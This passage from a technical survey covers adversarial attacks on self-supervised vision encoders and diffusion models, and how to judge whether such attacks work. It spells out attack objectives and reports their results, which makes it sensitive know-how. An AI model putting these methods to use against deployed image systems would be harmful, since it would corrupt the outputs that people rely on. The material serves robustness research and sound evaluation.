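The patch-token attack did nearly as much damage to each task as the attack designed for that task, without using either task's head. Ordinary distortions did far less damage. Heavily blurring the images left classification accuracy at 94.5%, and rotating them 90 degrees left it at 88.5%.

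The same kind of attack worked on other tasks. In a medium-difficulty search test on photographs of Oxford buildings, the smallest DINOv2's score fell from 67.3 to 1.1, and the largest's fell from 72.9 to 7.5. The accuracy of CLIP, which classifies images by matching them with text, fell from 55.95% to 0.03%. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, through its image encoder alone. Its captioning score fell from 131.4 to 16.4. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell less, from 95.9% to 76.0%, but a model can get many of those right by guessing.

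A feature-distance attack cut the base-size MAE's accuracy on ten easy ImageNet classes from 71.5% to 6.2%. An attack through the model's head cut it to 5.9%, so knowing the head made little difference here. Across the MAE family, however, Pulfer and colleagues report that feature-distance attacks did significantly worse than attacks through the head.

They also tried attacking earlier layers of the smallest DINOv2. Pushing the class token away from its original value reduced classification accuracy to 27.1% at layer 3 of 12 and to 7.5% at the last layer, but the same attack at layer 6 left accuracy at 91.1%. They had no explanation for this. The later layers evidently undid much of the change, so an attack that disturbs a network's internal activations may not disturb its output.

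An attacker who has only the public weights can still harm systems that adapt them lightly. Perturbations made on the public MAE reduced accuracy to 15.6% on a model fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small additions to the network and keeps its original weights. A fully fine-tuned model kept 87.3% accuracy under the same attack. Transfer between different encoders was also weak at 40 decibels. At a larger distortion of 32 decibels (about 6.4 brightness levels), perturbations made on iBOT, another self-supervised encoder, left the MAE with 49.5% accuracy under PGD and 13.5% under SIA, an attack designed for transfer. Whether an attack transfers therefore depends partly on the distortion budget and the search method.

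### Two axes, two different answers

An encoder with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show how objectives can disagree. Suppose the encoder multiplies the first coordinate by 5 and leaves the second alone, and the decoder reverses this:

f = diag(5, 1),  g = diag(0.2, 1)

The attacker may change the input by a vector of length 0.1.

| Perturbation | Change in the latent | Change in the reconstruction |
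|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A feature-distance attack finds the first axis. An attack on the reconstruction has the same effect in every direction, because the decoder divides by the same factor the encoder multiplied by. So someone who looked only at reconstructions would conclude that this autoencoder has no weak spot.

The effect of a perturbation on a task depends on which latent axis the task's head uses. Suppose the input (0.06, 0.06) has latent (0.3, 0.06), and a head answers "yes" when the first latent coordinate is positive. The perturbation (−0.1, 0) moves that coordinate to −0.2 and changes the answer. A head that uses only the second coordinate is unaffected, but it would fail under (0, −0.1), a perturbation that produces very little feature distance.

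With a factor of 1 instead of 5, the coordinate would go from 0.06 to −0.04, which would still change the first head's answer. The factor of 5 matters for systems that give both coordinates equal weight, such as an image search that ranks pictures by their distance in the latent. In such a search, a shift of 0.5 can move a picture past many more neighbors than a shift of 0.1 would. A large movement in the latent is a warning sign, but the harm depends on how a task uses it.

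A linear classifier uses only some of the information in an MAE's features, so a feature-distance attack may use much of its perturbation budget on directions that the classifier ignores. This could explain the gap that Pulfer and colleagues found in the MAE family.

The vulnerability can also be in the decoder. Suppose the encoder returns its input unchanged and the decoder multiplies the first coordinate by 5. Perturbations of equal size then move the latent equally far, so only an attack on the decoder's output finds the sensitive direction.

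### Turning the pretraining loss against the model

A self-supervised model already has a loss, and maximizing it seems the natural equivalent of attacking a classifier. For a contrastive encoder, a common choice is the InfoNCE loss:

L_contrastive = −log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s(z, z_j)/τ) ]

Here z and z⁺ are vectors for two altered copies of the same picture, s is cosine similarity and τ is a constant. The sum covers the matching copy and the other pictures in the batch. The vectors come from a projector, a small network that sits on top of the encoder during pretraining and that users discard afterward. To attack the full loss, an attacker needs the projector and a batch of other pictures, and must compute gradients through the random crops and color changes that produce the copies.

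Li and colleagues tested whether such an attack also fools a classifier. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one supervised and one contrastive, and attacked each with both losses at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. In both networks, raising one loss had only a limited effect on the other. They then analyzed the components of the contrastive loss to find what was weakening the attack. The table gives the classification accuracy under attack.

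| Attack objective | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 78.51% |
| Contrastive loss with projector and augmentation | 70.31% |
| Contrastive loss with projector only | 70.21% |
| Contrastive loss with augmentation only | 71.09% |
| Contrastive loss with neither | 59.76% |
| Feature distance alone | 33.20% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.78% |

In Li and colleagues' results, the attack got stronger only when they removed both the projector and the augmentation, although they write that removing either one is enough. Replacing the contrastive loss with plain feature distance helped even more. One possible reason is that the contrastive loss also rises when a picture's representation moves toward those of other pictures in the batch. On CIFAR-10, about a tenth of those pictures belong to the same class, and moving toward them doesn't help fool a classifier.

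The paper lists the cross-entropy figure under supervised learning in its table, but it never states which classifier was attacked. The text compares cross-entropy with feature distance as another way of attacking, which suggests that the classifier is the same contrastive encoder with a linear head. If so, the encoder has almost no robustness, and the 70.31% reflects a weak attack. If the figure belongs to the supervised network instead, the gap between 33.20% and 0.78% reflects a change of model as well as a change of attack objective. Feature distance is the stronger of the two label-free attacks under either reading.

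For an MAE with encoder f and decoder g, the attacker would maximize the error on the hidden patches:

max over δ of (1/|M|) · Σ_(i in M) ‖ g(f((x + δ)_V))_i − x_i ‖²

where V and M are again the visible and hidden patches. This requires the decoder and a choice of mask. Only the part of δ on visible patches has any effect, so a perturbation made for one mask may fail under another unless the attacker averages over many. The resulting failure is a bad guess at the hidden content. A classifier built on the encoder needn't fail too, since it receives the whole picture and never uses the decoder.

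In *AEMIM*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this objective for training and rejected it. They gave an MAE an extra pretraining task, reconstructing the clean picture from a perturbed one. When the perturbations maximized the reconstruction loss, the model's error on perturbed pictures fell well below its error on clean ones. Xiang and colleagues concluded that the extra task was interfering with the main one, and instead used the feature distance between the masked clean and masked perturbed pictures as the attack objective. This attack also takes less computation because it doesn't need the decoder, and it acts directly on the encoder, the only part that users keep.

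After fine-tuning, a small encoder trained with feature distance reached 81.4% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, compared with 81.1% for reconstruction loss and 80.9% for an ordinary MAE. These results measure how useful the perturbations are for training, so they don't show which attack is stronger.

Oddly, perturbations designed to raise the reconstruction error end up lowering it. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to overly strong regularization. Another possibility is that the perturbations reveal information about the hidden pixels. They are computed from a gradient that depends on the difference between the predicted and true hidden pixels, so they can leave a faint trace of the hidden content in the visible patches, and a model trained on many such pictures could learn to use it. Xiang and colleagues' feature-distance attack can't leak information this way because it never uses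 the hidden pixels. If this explanation is right, an MAE can learn to use an invisible signal for reconstruction, but that signal comes from the attack and may not occur in natural pictures.

For a diffusion model, the equivalent attack maximizes the error in the noise guess:

max over δ of the average over t and e of ‖ e − e_θ( √(a_t) · (x + δ) + √(1 − a_t) · e, t ) ‖²

The attacker needs the denoiser and must average over many timesteps and noise samples. In a latent diffusion model, the attacker must also compute gradients through the compressor. *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (Guo, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes AdvDM, an earlier attack that targets noise prediction to protect pictures from unwanted editing. Worse noise predictions would disrupt image generation, but they are only indirect evidence about the denoiser's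 internal features. To target those features, an attacker can apply feature distance to the layer that produces them, averaging over any added noise.

### Three places to attack a variational autoencoder

An attacker can target a VAE's latent, its output or its posterior, which is the distribution that the encoder's means μ and variances σ² describe.

The simplest attack on the latent moves the means as far as possible. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, approximated the encoder by a linear function near the clean image:

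‖ μ(x + δ) − μ(x) ‖² ≈ ‖ Jδ ‖²

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each latent mean changes with each pixel. The best perturbation of a given length points in the direction that J stretches most. In the two-axis example, J is diag(5, 1), so that direction is the first axis. The attacker needs to compute J only once per image, but the linear approximation gets worse as perturbations grow.

An attack on the output maximizes ‖ g(f(x + δ)) − g(f(x)) ‖², or pulls the reconstruction toward another image. It requires the decoder g as well as the encoder f. According to Guo and colleagues, most earlier attacks on VAEs tried to corrupt the reconstruction by changing either the input or the latent.

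The targeted attack that Kuzina and colleagues used works on the posterior:

min over δ of ½ KL( q(z | x + δ) ‖ q(z | x′) ) + ½ KL( q(z | x′) ‖ q(z | x + δ) )

where q(z | x) is the distribution that the encoder outputs for picture x. Unlike plain distance, the KL divergence takes the variances into account. If two posteriors have the same variance, a difference of d between their means contributes d²/(2σ²). A difference of 0.5 therefore counts for 1,250 when the standard deviation is 0.01, but only about 0.03 when it is 2. The attack concentrates on the latent numbers that the encoder is most certain about.

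Kuzina and colleagues used this objective on NVAE, a VAE with many levels of latents, trained on pictures of faces. They measured similarity with a structural index that equals 1 for identical pictures. The perturbed faces were almost identical to the originals, at 0.99. When the attack targeted only the top level of latents, the similarity between the reconstructions of the original and perturbed faces fell to 0.25. When it targeted eight levels, their measure of change in the latent rose from 270 to 803, but the reconstructions were more alike, at 0.46. Part of the rise may come from counting more levels. Even so, measuring change in the latent and measuring change in the output can rank attacks differently in a real network, as in the two-axis example.

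Their tests on small VAEs trained on clothing images support the same conclusion. Increasing the weight of the KL penalty during training reduced how much attacks changed the latent. But the reconstructions of perturbed images still looked more like the attacker's target than the original, so the apparent gain in robustness did not extend to the output.

The attack that Guo and colleagues propose needs no target picture. They named it after posterior collapse, a training failure in which a VAE's encoder gives every picture the same uninformative distribution. Their attack tries to cause the same thing in a trained model, one picture at a time, by pulling the posterior toward a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v:

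min over δ of ½ · Σ_i ( (σ_i² + μ_i²)/v − 1 + ln(v/σ_i²) )

They set v to 0.00000001, so the first term outweighs the rest unless the latent is already close to zero. The attack in effect shrinks all the means and variances, leaving the diffusion model with a nearly blank latent. They print the update step as gradient ascent, which would do the opposite, but state that their experiments followed the minimization. Unlike an untargeted feature-distance attack, which has no fixed target, this attack pushes every image toward the same latent.

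The attacker needs only the VAE encoder, which holds 3.39% of the latent diffusion model's parameters. Different versions of Stable Diffusion have similar encoders, so a perturbation made on one may work on another. Guo and colleagues aimed to make the edited image no longer resemble the original.

### Attacking attention

In a vision transformer, attention determines how much each patch draws on every other patch. Each attention layer has several units, called heads (unrelated to task heads), and in each of them every patch distributes a total weight of 1 over all the tokens. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, made the perturbed weights overlap as little as possible with the clean ones:

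min over δ of Σ_heads (1/N²) · Σ_(r, c) A_rc(x) · A_rc(x + δ)

A_rc is the weight that patch r gives to patch c in the last layer, and N is the number of patches. Suppose a patch gives weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to three others. The overlap (dot product) of these weights with themselves is 0.66. If the attack changes them to 0, 0.5 and 0.5, their overlap with the original weights is only 0.10, mainly because the patch that had the largest weight now has none.

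Silva and colleagues also combined this objective with feature distance, rescaling the two at every step so that neither dominated. The distance term needs a minus sign, because their formula as printed would make the clean and perturbed representations more similar. The attacker needs the model's internal attention weights, but no labels, text or task head.

For classification at a budget of 2/255, the feature-distance attack succeeded on 97.9% of images, the attention attack on 86.4%, and the two combined on 98.4%. For captioning at 8/255, the attention attack did more damage, lowering the score from 1.29 to 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the feature-distance attack. The attention attack was also stronger on depth estimation with the base-size DINOv2, raising the error from 0.46 to 1.35, compared with 1.07 for the feature-distance attack. Attacking the depth model's own output raised the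 error to 2.74, so both attacks did much less damage than was possible.

Silva and colleagues conclude that attention matters most for tasks that depend on spatial relations, while the overall representation matters most for classification and search. The captioning and depth results support this, but the segmentation results are less clear. The attention objective reduced the segmentation score from 0.420 to 0.008, and the feature-distance objective reduced it to 0.026. Pulfer and colleagues' patch-token attack was also very effective against segmentation, although it did not target attention. The choice between the class token and the patch tokens may matter as much as the choice between features and attention.

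The attack should apply directly to an MAE, whose encoder is a vision transformer, but Silva and colleagues tested neither MAEs nor diffusion models.

### One perturbation for many images

A universal attack looks for a single perturbation that works on most pictures:

max over δ of the average over x of d( f(x + δ), f(x) )

where d is some measure of distance. The attacker needs the encoder and a collection of pictures to average over. Once the perturbation is ready, applying it to a new picture takes no further optimization.

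AdvEncoder, which Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, trains a generator network to turn a fixed sample of noise into the perturbation. Its loss has three parts. The first separates each perturbed picture's representation from that of its clean version, relative to other pictures. The second rewards changes to fine texture, which Zhou and colleagues intended to replace the guidance of labels. The third keeps the perturbation small. If the texture filter is linear, as such filters usually are, the second part measures how much fine detail the perturbation contains, regardless of the picture.

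Zhou and colleagues tested AdvEncoder on 14 encoders at a budget of 10/255. Most of the encoders were contrastive or closely related, and none was an MAE or a diffusion model. The attacker did not know the pretraining data or the eventual task. Averaged over eight combinations of attack images and classification tasks, the success rate ranged from 61% to 88% for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 83% for those pretrained on ImageNet. (In a task with ten classes, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time.) In a separate comparison on six ImageNet encoders, AdvEncoder succeeded on 53% to 62% of images, while the original universal attack succeeded on 42% to 49%, even when given a classification head.

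Zhou and colleagues also report that the perturbation remained effective after they fully fine-tuned one of the encoders. This seems to conflict with Pulfer and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning restored most of the accuracy. Both results could be right, because the studies used different encoders and fine-tuning data, and the 10/255 limit in the first study allows much larger changes than the root-mean-square change of 2.5 levels in the second.

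We would expect universal perturbations to work on an encoder that magnifies certain directions. If f is linear, f(x + δ) − f(x) equals f(δ), which is the same for every picture. In the two-axis example, the perturbation (0.1, 0) moves every latent by 0.5. But a perturbation containing a real pattern, such as a faint texture typical of one class, could also work on many pictures at once.

In Zhou and colleagues' plots of the representations, the perturbed pictures form their own cluster, away from the clean ones. A linear encoder would move all the pictures by the same amount and keep them as spread out as before, so clustering would mean that the perturbation partly overrides the content of each picture. The plots are only weak evidence of this, because two-dimensional plots of this kind distort distances, and either a class-like pattern or an encoder that responds too strongly to fine texture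 could produce the cluster.

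## How to tell whether an attack worked

An attack can move a representation a long way without hurting performance on a task, as in the two-axis example. An attack can also fail because someone ran it badly, which makes a weak encoder look robust. Researchers therefore measure an attack's success separately from the objective it optimizes, and no single score covers every kind of failure.

### What the scores measure

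Robust accuracy is the share of test images a model still classifies correctly under attack. It depends on whether the encoder is fine-tuned or tested with a linear probe. The measured value is an upper limit, because a better attack can lower it. Papers also differ in whether they calculate the share from all test images or only from those the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model gets 80 of 100 images right and an attack leaves 40 right, robust accuracy is 40% by the first method and 50% by the second.

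Representation distance needs no labels, but its raw value depends on the encoder's scale. Latent amplification corrects for scale but doesn't account for the direction of the shift. Suppose a head chooses between two classes by the sign of w · z, where z is a representation of 768 numbers and w has length 1, and that w · z is 2 for some picture. A shift of length 20 at right angles to w leaves this value at 2, and a shift of length 20 in a random direction typically changes it by only 0.7. But a shift of length 2.1 directly against w changes the predicted class. Even larger shifts can leave search results unchanged, because the ranking by distance stays the same if the query and every picture in the collection move by the same vector.

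A small shift in an encoder's features can also ruin its performance on a task. Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, attacked a self-supervised encoder at a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) until its classifier got every image wrong. In a two-dimensional plot, the perturbed images still lay near clean images of their true class. Such plots distort distances, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. A new head on the same frozen encoder, trained on clean and perturbed images of nine classes, averaged 87.3% accuracy on attacks made against the original head. Those attacks had apparently moved the images' features across the original head's decision boundary without erasing the information about their class. Attacks made against the new head would probably lower its accuracy further.

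The usual measure of reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between pixels. An MAE predicts hidden patches imperfectly even on clean images, so only the increase over the clean error measures the attack's effect.

When the attack targets an image editor, researchers compare the edited outputs, usually with one of three scores. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and equals 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS compares the activations that two pictures produce in a pretrained network, with weights fitted to human judgments of similarity, and equals 0 for identical pictures. That network can itself be fooled by small perturbations. FID compares two collections instead of two pictures. It summarizes each collection's features in a pretrained classifier by their mean m and covariance C, and computes

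FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2) )

An editor that ignored its input and produced attractive, unrelated pictures could get a good FID and a very low SSIM. Diffusion editors also give different outputs for different random seeds, so a low SSIM is little evidence that an attack worked unless two edits of the clean picture, made with different seeds, have a much higher SSIM with each other.

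Segmentation scores divide the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover. Two 100-pixel regions that share 50 pixels score 50/150, or 0.33. Depth scores are usually a root-mean-square error, which has no upper limit, so a few pixels with very large errors can dominate the score.

### One encoder, several tasks

In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) tested DINO and DINOv2 encoders on classification, segmentation and depth estimation, with a linear layer for each task. They compared a feature-distance attack with attacks through each task's own output, mostly using 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. They also tested a DINO encoder fine-tuned for robustness with DeACL, which trains an encoder to give clean and perturbed images similar representations.

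| Test | Encoder | Clean | Feature distance | Task attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | Hardened | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| STL-10 accuracy | Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Hardened | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| PASCAL VOC segmentation | Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| | Hardened | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| NYU depth error (lower is better) | Ordinary | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
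| | Hardened | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

The hardened encoder would appear robust if it were tested only with the feature-distance attack. But that attack closely resembles the one DeACL trains against, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, warn against testing a defense only with the attack used to train it. STL-10, the partial exception, is a subset of ImageNet, the dataset Kowalczuk's team used to harden the encoder.

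The gap may exist because hardening made most feature shifts smaller but left small ones in the directions a head uses, or because the feature-distance attack failed to find larger shifts. The benchmark results don't distinguish between these explanations. The benchmark also tests at twice the budget used for hardening and includes no MAE or diffusion model.

### Why one run of PGD is not enough

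Unlike the zeros in the table, the 0.73 needs further checking because PGD may have missed perturbations. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two common reasons for such failures.

The trouble with cross-entropy is that its gradient shrinks as the model grows more confident. If the correct class leads its only rival by 20 points before the scores become probabilities, the rival's probability is about 0.000000002. Multiplying all the scores by 10 changes no decision, but the lead becomes 200 and the rival's probability falls to around 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero and PGD stands still. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

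DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z_first − z_third )

where z_y is the correct class's score, and z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the top and bottom alike, so the loss stays the same.

Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the attack, starting at twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.

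Their test suite, AutoAttack, combines four attacks: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with a version of DLR that targets specific wrong classes, FAB (which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer) and Square Attack (a random search that uses no gradients). An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. The table gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 models at budgets of about 8/255.

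| Attack | Adversarial training | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.14% | 93.52% | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | 0.00% | 18.50% |
| Originally reported | 47.04% | 31.4% | 52.4% |

Defense A looks almost invulnerable to one attack but has no robustness against another. Defense B's accuracy is lower under the combined attacks than under any single one, because different attacks break different images. Across 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the model's original paper reported in all but one case, and the gap was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases.

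*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark. AutoAttack can be stronger than PGD even when PGD runs for many steps. When Li and colleagues attacked a classifier that had been trained on a robust dataset, using a perturbation limit of 4/255, accuracy fell to 14.35% under 1,000 steps of PGD and to 12.37% under AutoAttack. But AutoAttack needs class scores, so it can only test an encoder through a probe or other classifier, and it can't measure damage to depth estimates or reconstructions.

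### When the gradient is no guide

A model has masked gradients if adversarial examples exist but its gradients don't help find them. Defense B shows a typical symptom, since a random search did better than attacks with full access to the network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defense's design can mask gradients. Operations such as rounding leave no usable gradient, random operations change the gradient at every run, and long chains of computation can make it vanish or explode. Of nine defenses accepted at one conference, seven relied on such effects, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the other partly.

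An encoder that rounds its latent to a fixed vocabulary has no useful gradient through the rounding step, a denoiser that draws fresh noise has a gradient that varies between runs, and a system that runs many denoising steps may have a gradient that vanishes or explodes. To get around the rounding, an attacker can compute the output normally but substitute a smooth function when computing the gradient.

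Backpropagating through a long chain of denoising steps also takes so much memory that researchers often approximate the gradient. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) avoids the approximation by storing the picture after each step and recomputing the steps one at a time during the backward pass. The paper tests this attack on diffusion purification, a defense that adds noise to a picture and denoises it before classification. On one purifier, accuracy was 64.70% under an earlier attack that used a substitute loss and 40.20% under the full-gradient attack.

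### Encoders that give a different answer each time

An MAE's reconstructions depend on a random mask, and denoiser features often depend on added noise, so a gradient computed from one random draw of the mask or noise may be mostly noise itself. Suppose a pixel's gradient averages 0.1 across draws, with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 67%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%.

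Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the name for averaging in this way. With r for the random mask or noise and K draws, the attacker replaces the gradient in each PGD step with

∇ E_r[ L(f(x + δ; r)) ] ≈ (1/K) · Σ_k ∇L( f(x + δ; r_k) )

Using several random draws per attack step produces a perturbation that works on most draws instead of one. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked the purifier DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy was 69.04% with one draw per step and 55.96% with ten. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) uses 20 draws per step and 200 steps, but only on 512 images because the attack requires so much computation. With that many images, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way.

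Randomness also complicates the score. A model that is right on 90% of independent random draws for every picture has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting 20 draws in a row right, even without a perturbation. If an attack lowers its accuracy per draw to 80%, that chance falls to about 1% (0.8²⁰).

| A picture counts as correct if | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One draw is right | 90% | 80% |
| Most of 20 draws are right | over 99.9% | 99.7% |
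| All 20 draws are right | 12% | 1% |

The same attack looks moderate, harmless or devastating depending on which of the three counting rules is used. Comparing the attacked 1% with the clean 90% gives a drop of 89 points, but 78 of those points come from the change in counting rule. The clean score also depends on how the errors are spread across pictures. If the model were always right on nine pictures in ten and always wrong on the rest, its clean score would be 90% under all three rules.

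Counting any failure can still be the right choice. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly and needs only one mistake. A random model is weaker against such an attacker than the same model with its noise fixed. But the clean score must then also count any failure over repeated submissions.

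Averaging the model's output over many draws gives a steadier score. When Du's team increased the number of draws from 1 to 50 on the purifier above, clean accuracy rose from 85.69% to 92.94% and accuracy under attack fell from 40.20% to 35.29%. With a single draw, the model sometimes misclassifies a clean picture it usually gets right, or correctly classifies an attacked picture it usually gets wrong, and averaging removes these chance results.

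AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses averages 20 gradients per step. Croce and Hein left FAB out of it because FAB's perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can make them fail. Liu and colleagues later found a flaw in the published code, which accepted a perturbation as soon as it caused one wrong answer. Many of these perturbations failed when retested with new random noise, so the model's measured accuracy was too high. Without a retest, counting that one wrong answer as a success can make accuracy look too low. After they changed the code to test each candidate on 20 random draws and keep the most damaging, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 62.11% to 56.25%.

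Fixing the random draw is a useful way to test an attack. If the attack still fails, it is probably broken, according to Carlini and colleagues. For purifiers, though, the results conflict. Liu's team found that most of the robustness disappeared once the attacker knew every random value, but Lucas's team still measured 67% accuracy for DiffPure with fixed noise, compared with 88% with fresh noise. The gradients may explain the difference, since Liu's team used exact gradients and Lucas's team used DiffPure's published code, which approximates them.

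### Checks a reader can apply

Readers can spot many bad evaluations from their results tables. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. In tests by Rando and colleagues, a supervised ResNet-50 under the one-step fast gradient sign method had 8.0% accuracy at a budget of 0.03 but 24.3% at 0.1. PGD reduced accuracy to 0.1% and 0.0% at the same budgets, so the rise came from the single large step overshooting, not from greater robustness. With a large enough budget, accuracy should reach the level of guessing or below, because at 0.5 on a 0 to 1 scale, an attacker can turn any picture solid gray.

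Giving an attack more steps should not raise the model's accuracy. Carlini's team suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack does no better, which is a sign that it has converged. Accuracy under attack also should not exceed clean accuracy, since the attacker could always leave the image unchanged. For an encoder with random outputs, small violations may be due to chance, so it's worth checking how many images and random draws were used before reading much into the irregular published results for denoiser features.

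An ensemble of attacks should never look weaker than one of the attacks in it. DiffPure's 62.11% accuracy under AutoAttack was suspicious because plain PGD with ten draws had already lowered accuracy to 55.96%. Attacks with access to the weights should also beat attacks without it, and an attack through a task's head should damage that task at least as much as a feature-distance attack does.

A model can pass such checks even when its score comes from masked gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examined a defense that adds noise inside the network and shows none of the five warning signs that Athalye's team listed. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, the noise seemed to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients per step, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the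 noise.

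## Whether non-robust features carry reconstruction information

A supervised network can learn "deer" from perturbed pictures of cats because training on the labels teaches it to use the perturbation. A masked autoencoder has no labels, so an invisible pattern is useful to it only if it helps restore missing pixels. Li and colleagues tested this idea most directly by training several kinds of encoder on pictures whose labels matched only a non-robust pattern. They also made new such patterns by attacking a model's own reconstructions.

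Li and colleagues' doubts about non-robust features came from backdoor attacks, in which someone stamps a meaningless pattern on some of the training pictures and gives them all the same label. The network then predicts that label whenever the pattern appears, so a pattern can be useful for classification even if it is unrelated to what the picture shows. They reasoned that a real feature, such as an edge or a texture, should help a model whatever its training objective, whereas a shortcut might help with only one.

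### Usefulness within and across paradigms

Ilyas and colleagues defined a feature as a function that turns a picture into a number. Li and colleagues instead treat a feature g as a filter, which turns a picture into another picture that keeps only certain patterns. Training with a learning paradigm T (supervised, contrastive, masked image modeling or diffusion) on the filtered pictures gives an encoder f_T,g. The usefulness of g within that paradigm is the best accuracy that any linear probe p reaches on the encoder:

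U(g, T) = max over p of P[ p(f_T,g(x)) = y ]

Some paradigms do better than others even on ordinary pictures. To correct for this, they divide by the accuracy that the same paradigm reaches when it trains on unfiltered pictures:

RU(g, T) = U(g, T) / U(all features, T)

The cross-paradigm score is the lowest of these ratios. A feature that scores 0.9 with three paradigms and 0.3 with the fourth gets 0.3, so one badly trained encoder can make a feature look useless. The ratio doesn't drop to zero when an encoder learns nothing. If an encoder gets 80% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and only the 10% expected from guessing after training on filtered images, its ratio is 10/80, or about 0.13.

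### Four kinds of encoder trained on filtered pictures

Li and colleagues made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, using supervised networks as filters, as Ilyas and colleagues had. They then trained a supervised ResNet, SimCLR (a contrastive encoder), an MAE and a DDPM (the diffusion model of Ho and colleagues) on each version. For the DDPM, they averaged the activations of one layer in the second half of the denoiser. They trained each probe on the same filtered images as its encoder and tested it on ordinary ones. The table gives the relative usefulness.

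| Pictures | MAE | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 |

On CIFAR-10, the worst case is 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. For Tiny-ImageNet, the paper lists worst cases of 0.672 and 0.134, but the lowest values in its rows are 0.691 and 0.074. Correcting this widens the gap between the two. Under supervised training on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the non-robust pictures were slightly more useful than the robust ones.

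Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one paradigm. The scores are low but probably above chance. If the contrastive encoder got 78.51% on ordinary pictures, the clean accuracy in their attack experiments, then a ratio of 0.433 means 34% on a ten-class task, where guessing gives 10%. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so guessing gives 0.5%, and even the ratio of 0.074 is above chance if the encoder trained on ordinary pictures gets more than 7% right.

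A bigger difficulty is that the supervised encoder was trained with labels, while the self-supervised encoders had none until the probe was trained. A non-robust picture looks like the picture it started from, say a truck, but has the label of another picture, say a frog. Only the invisible pattern predicts the label "frog", so supervised training pushes the encoder to learn that pattern. An MAE could learn a good representation of trucks from these pictures, and its probe would still fail, because the trucks have nothing to do with the labels.

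The low score therefore shows only that the encoder didn't keep the invisible pattern in a form that a linear probe can detect. The encoder may still have learned something useful from the pictures. The robust pictures avoid this problem because their visible content matches their labels. Li and colleagues limited the change in a non-robust picture to an l2 norm of 0.5 but put no limit on the change in a robust one. Probing the same encoders on ordinary pictures with the right labels would distinguish a bad encoder from a good one that didn't keep the pattern.

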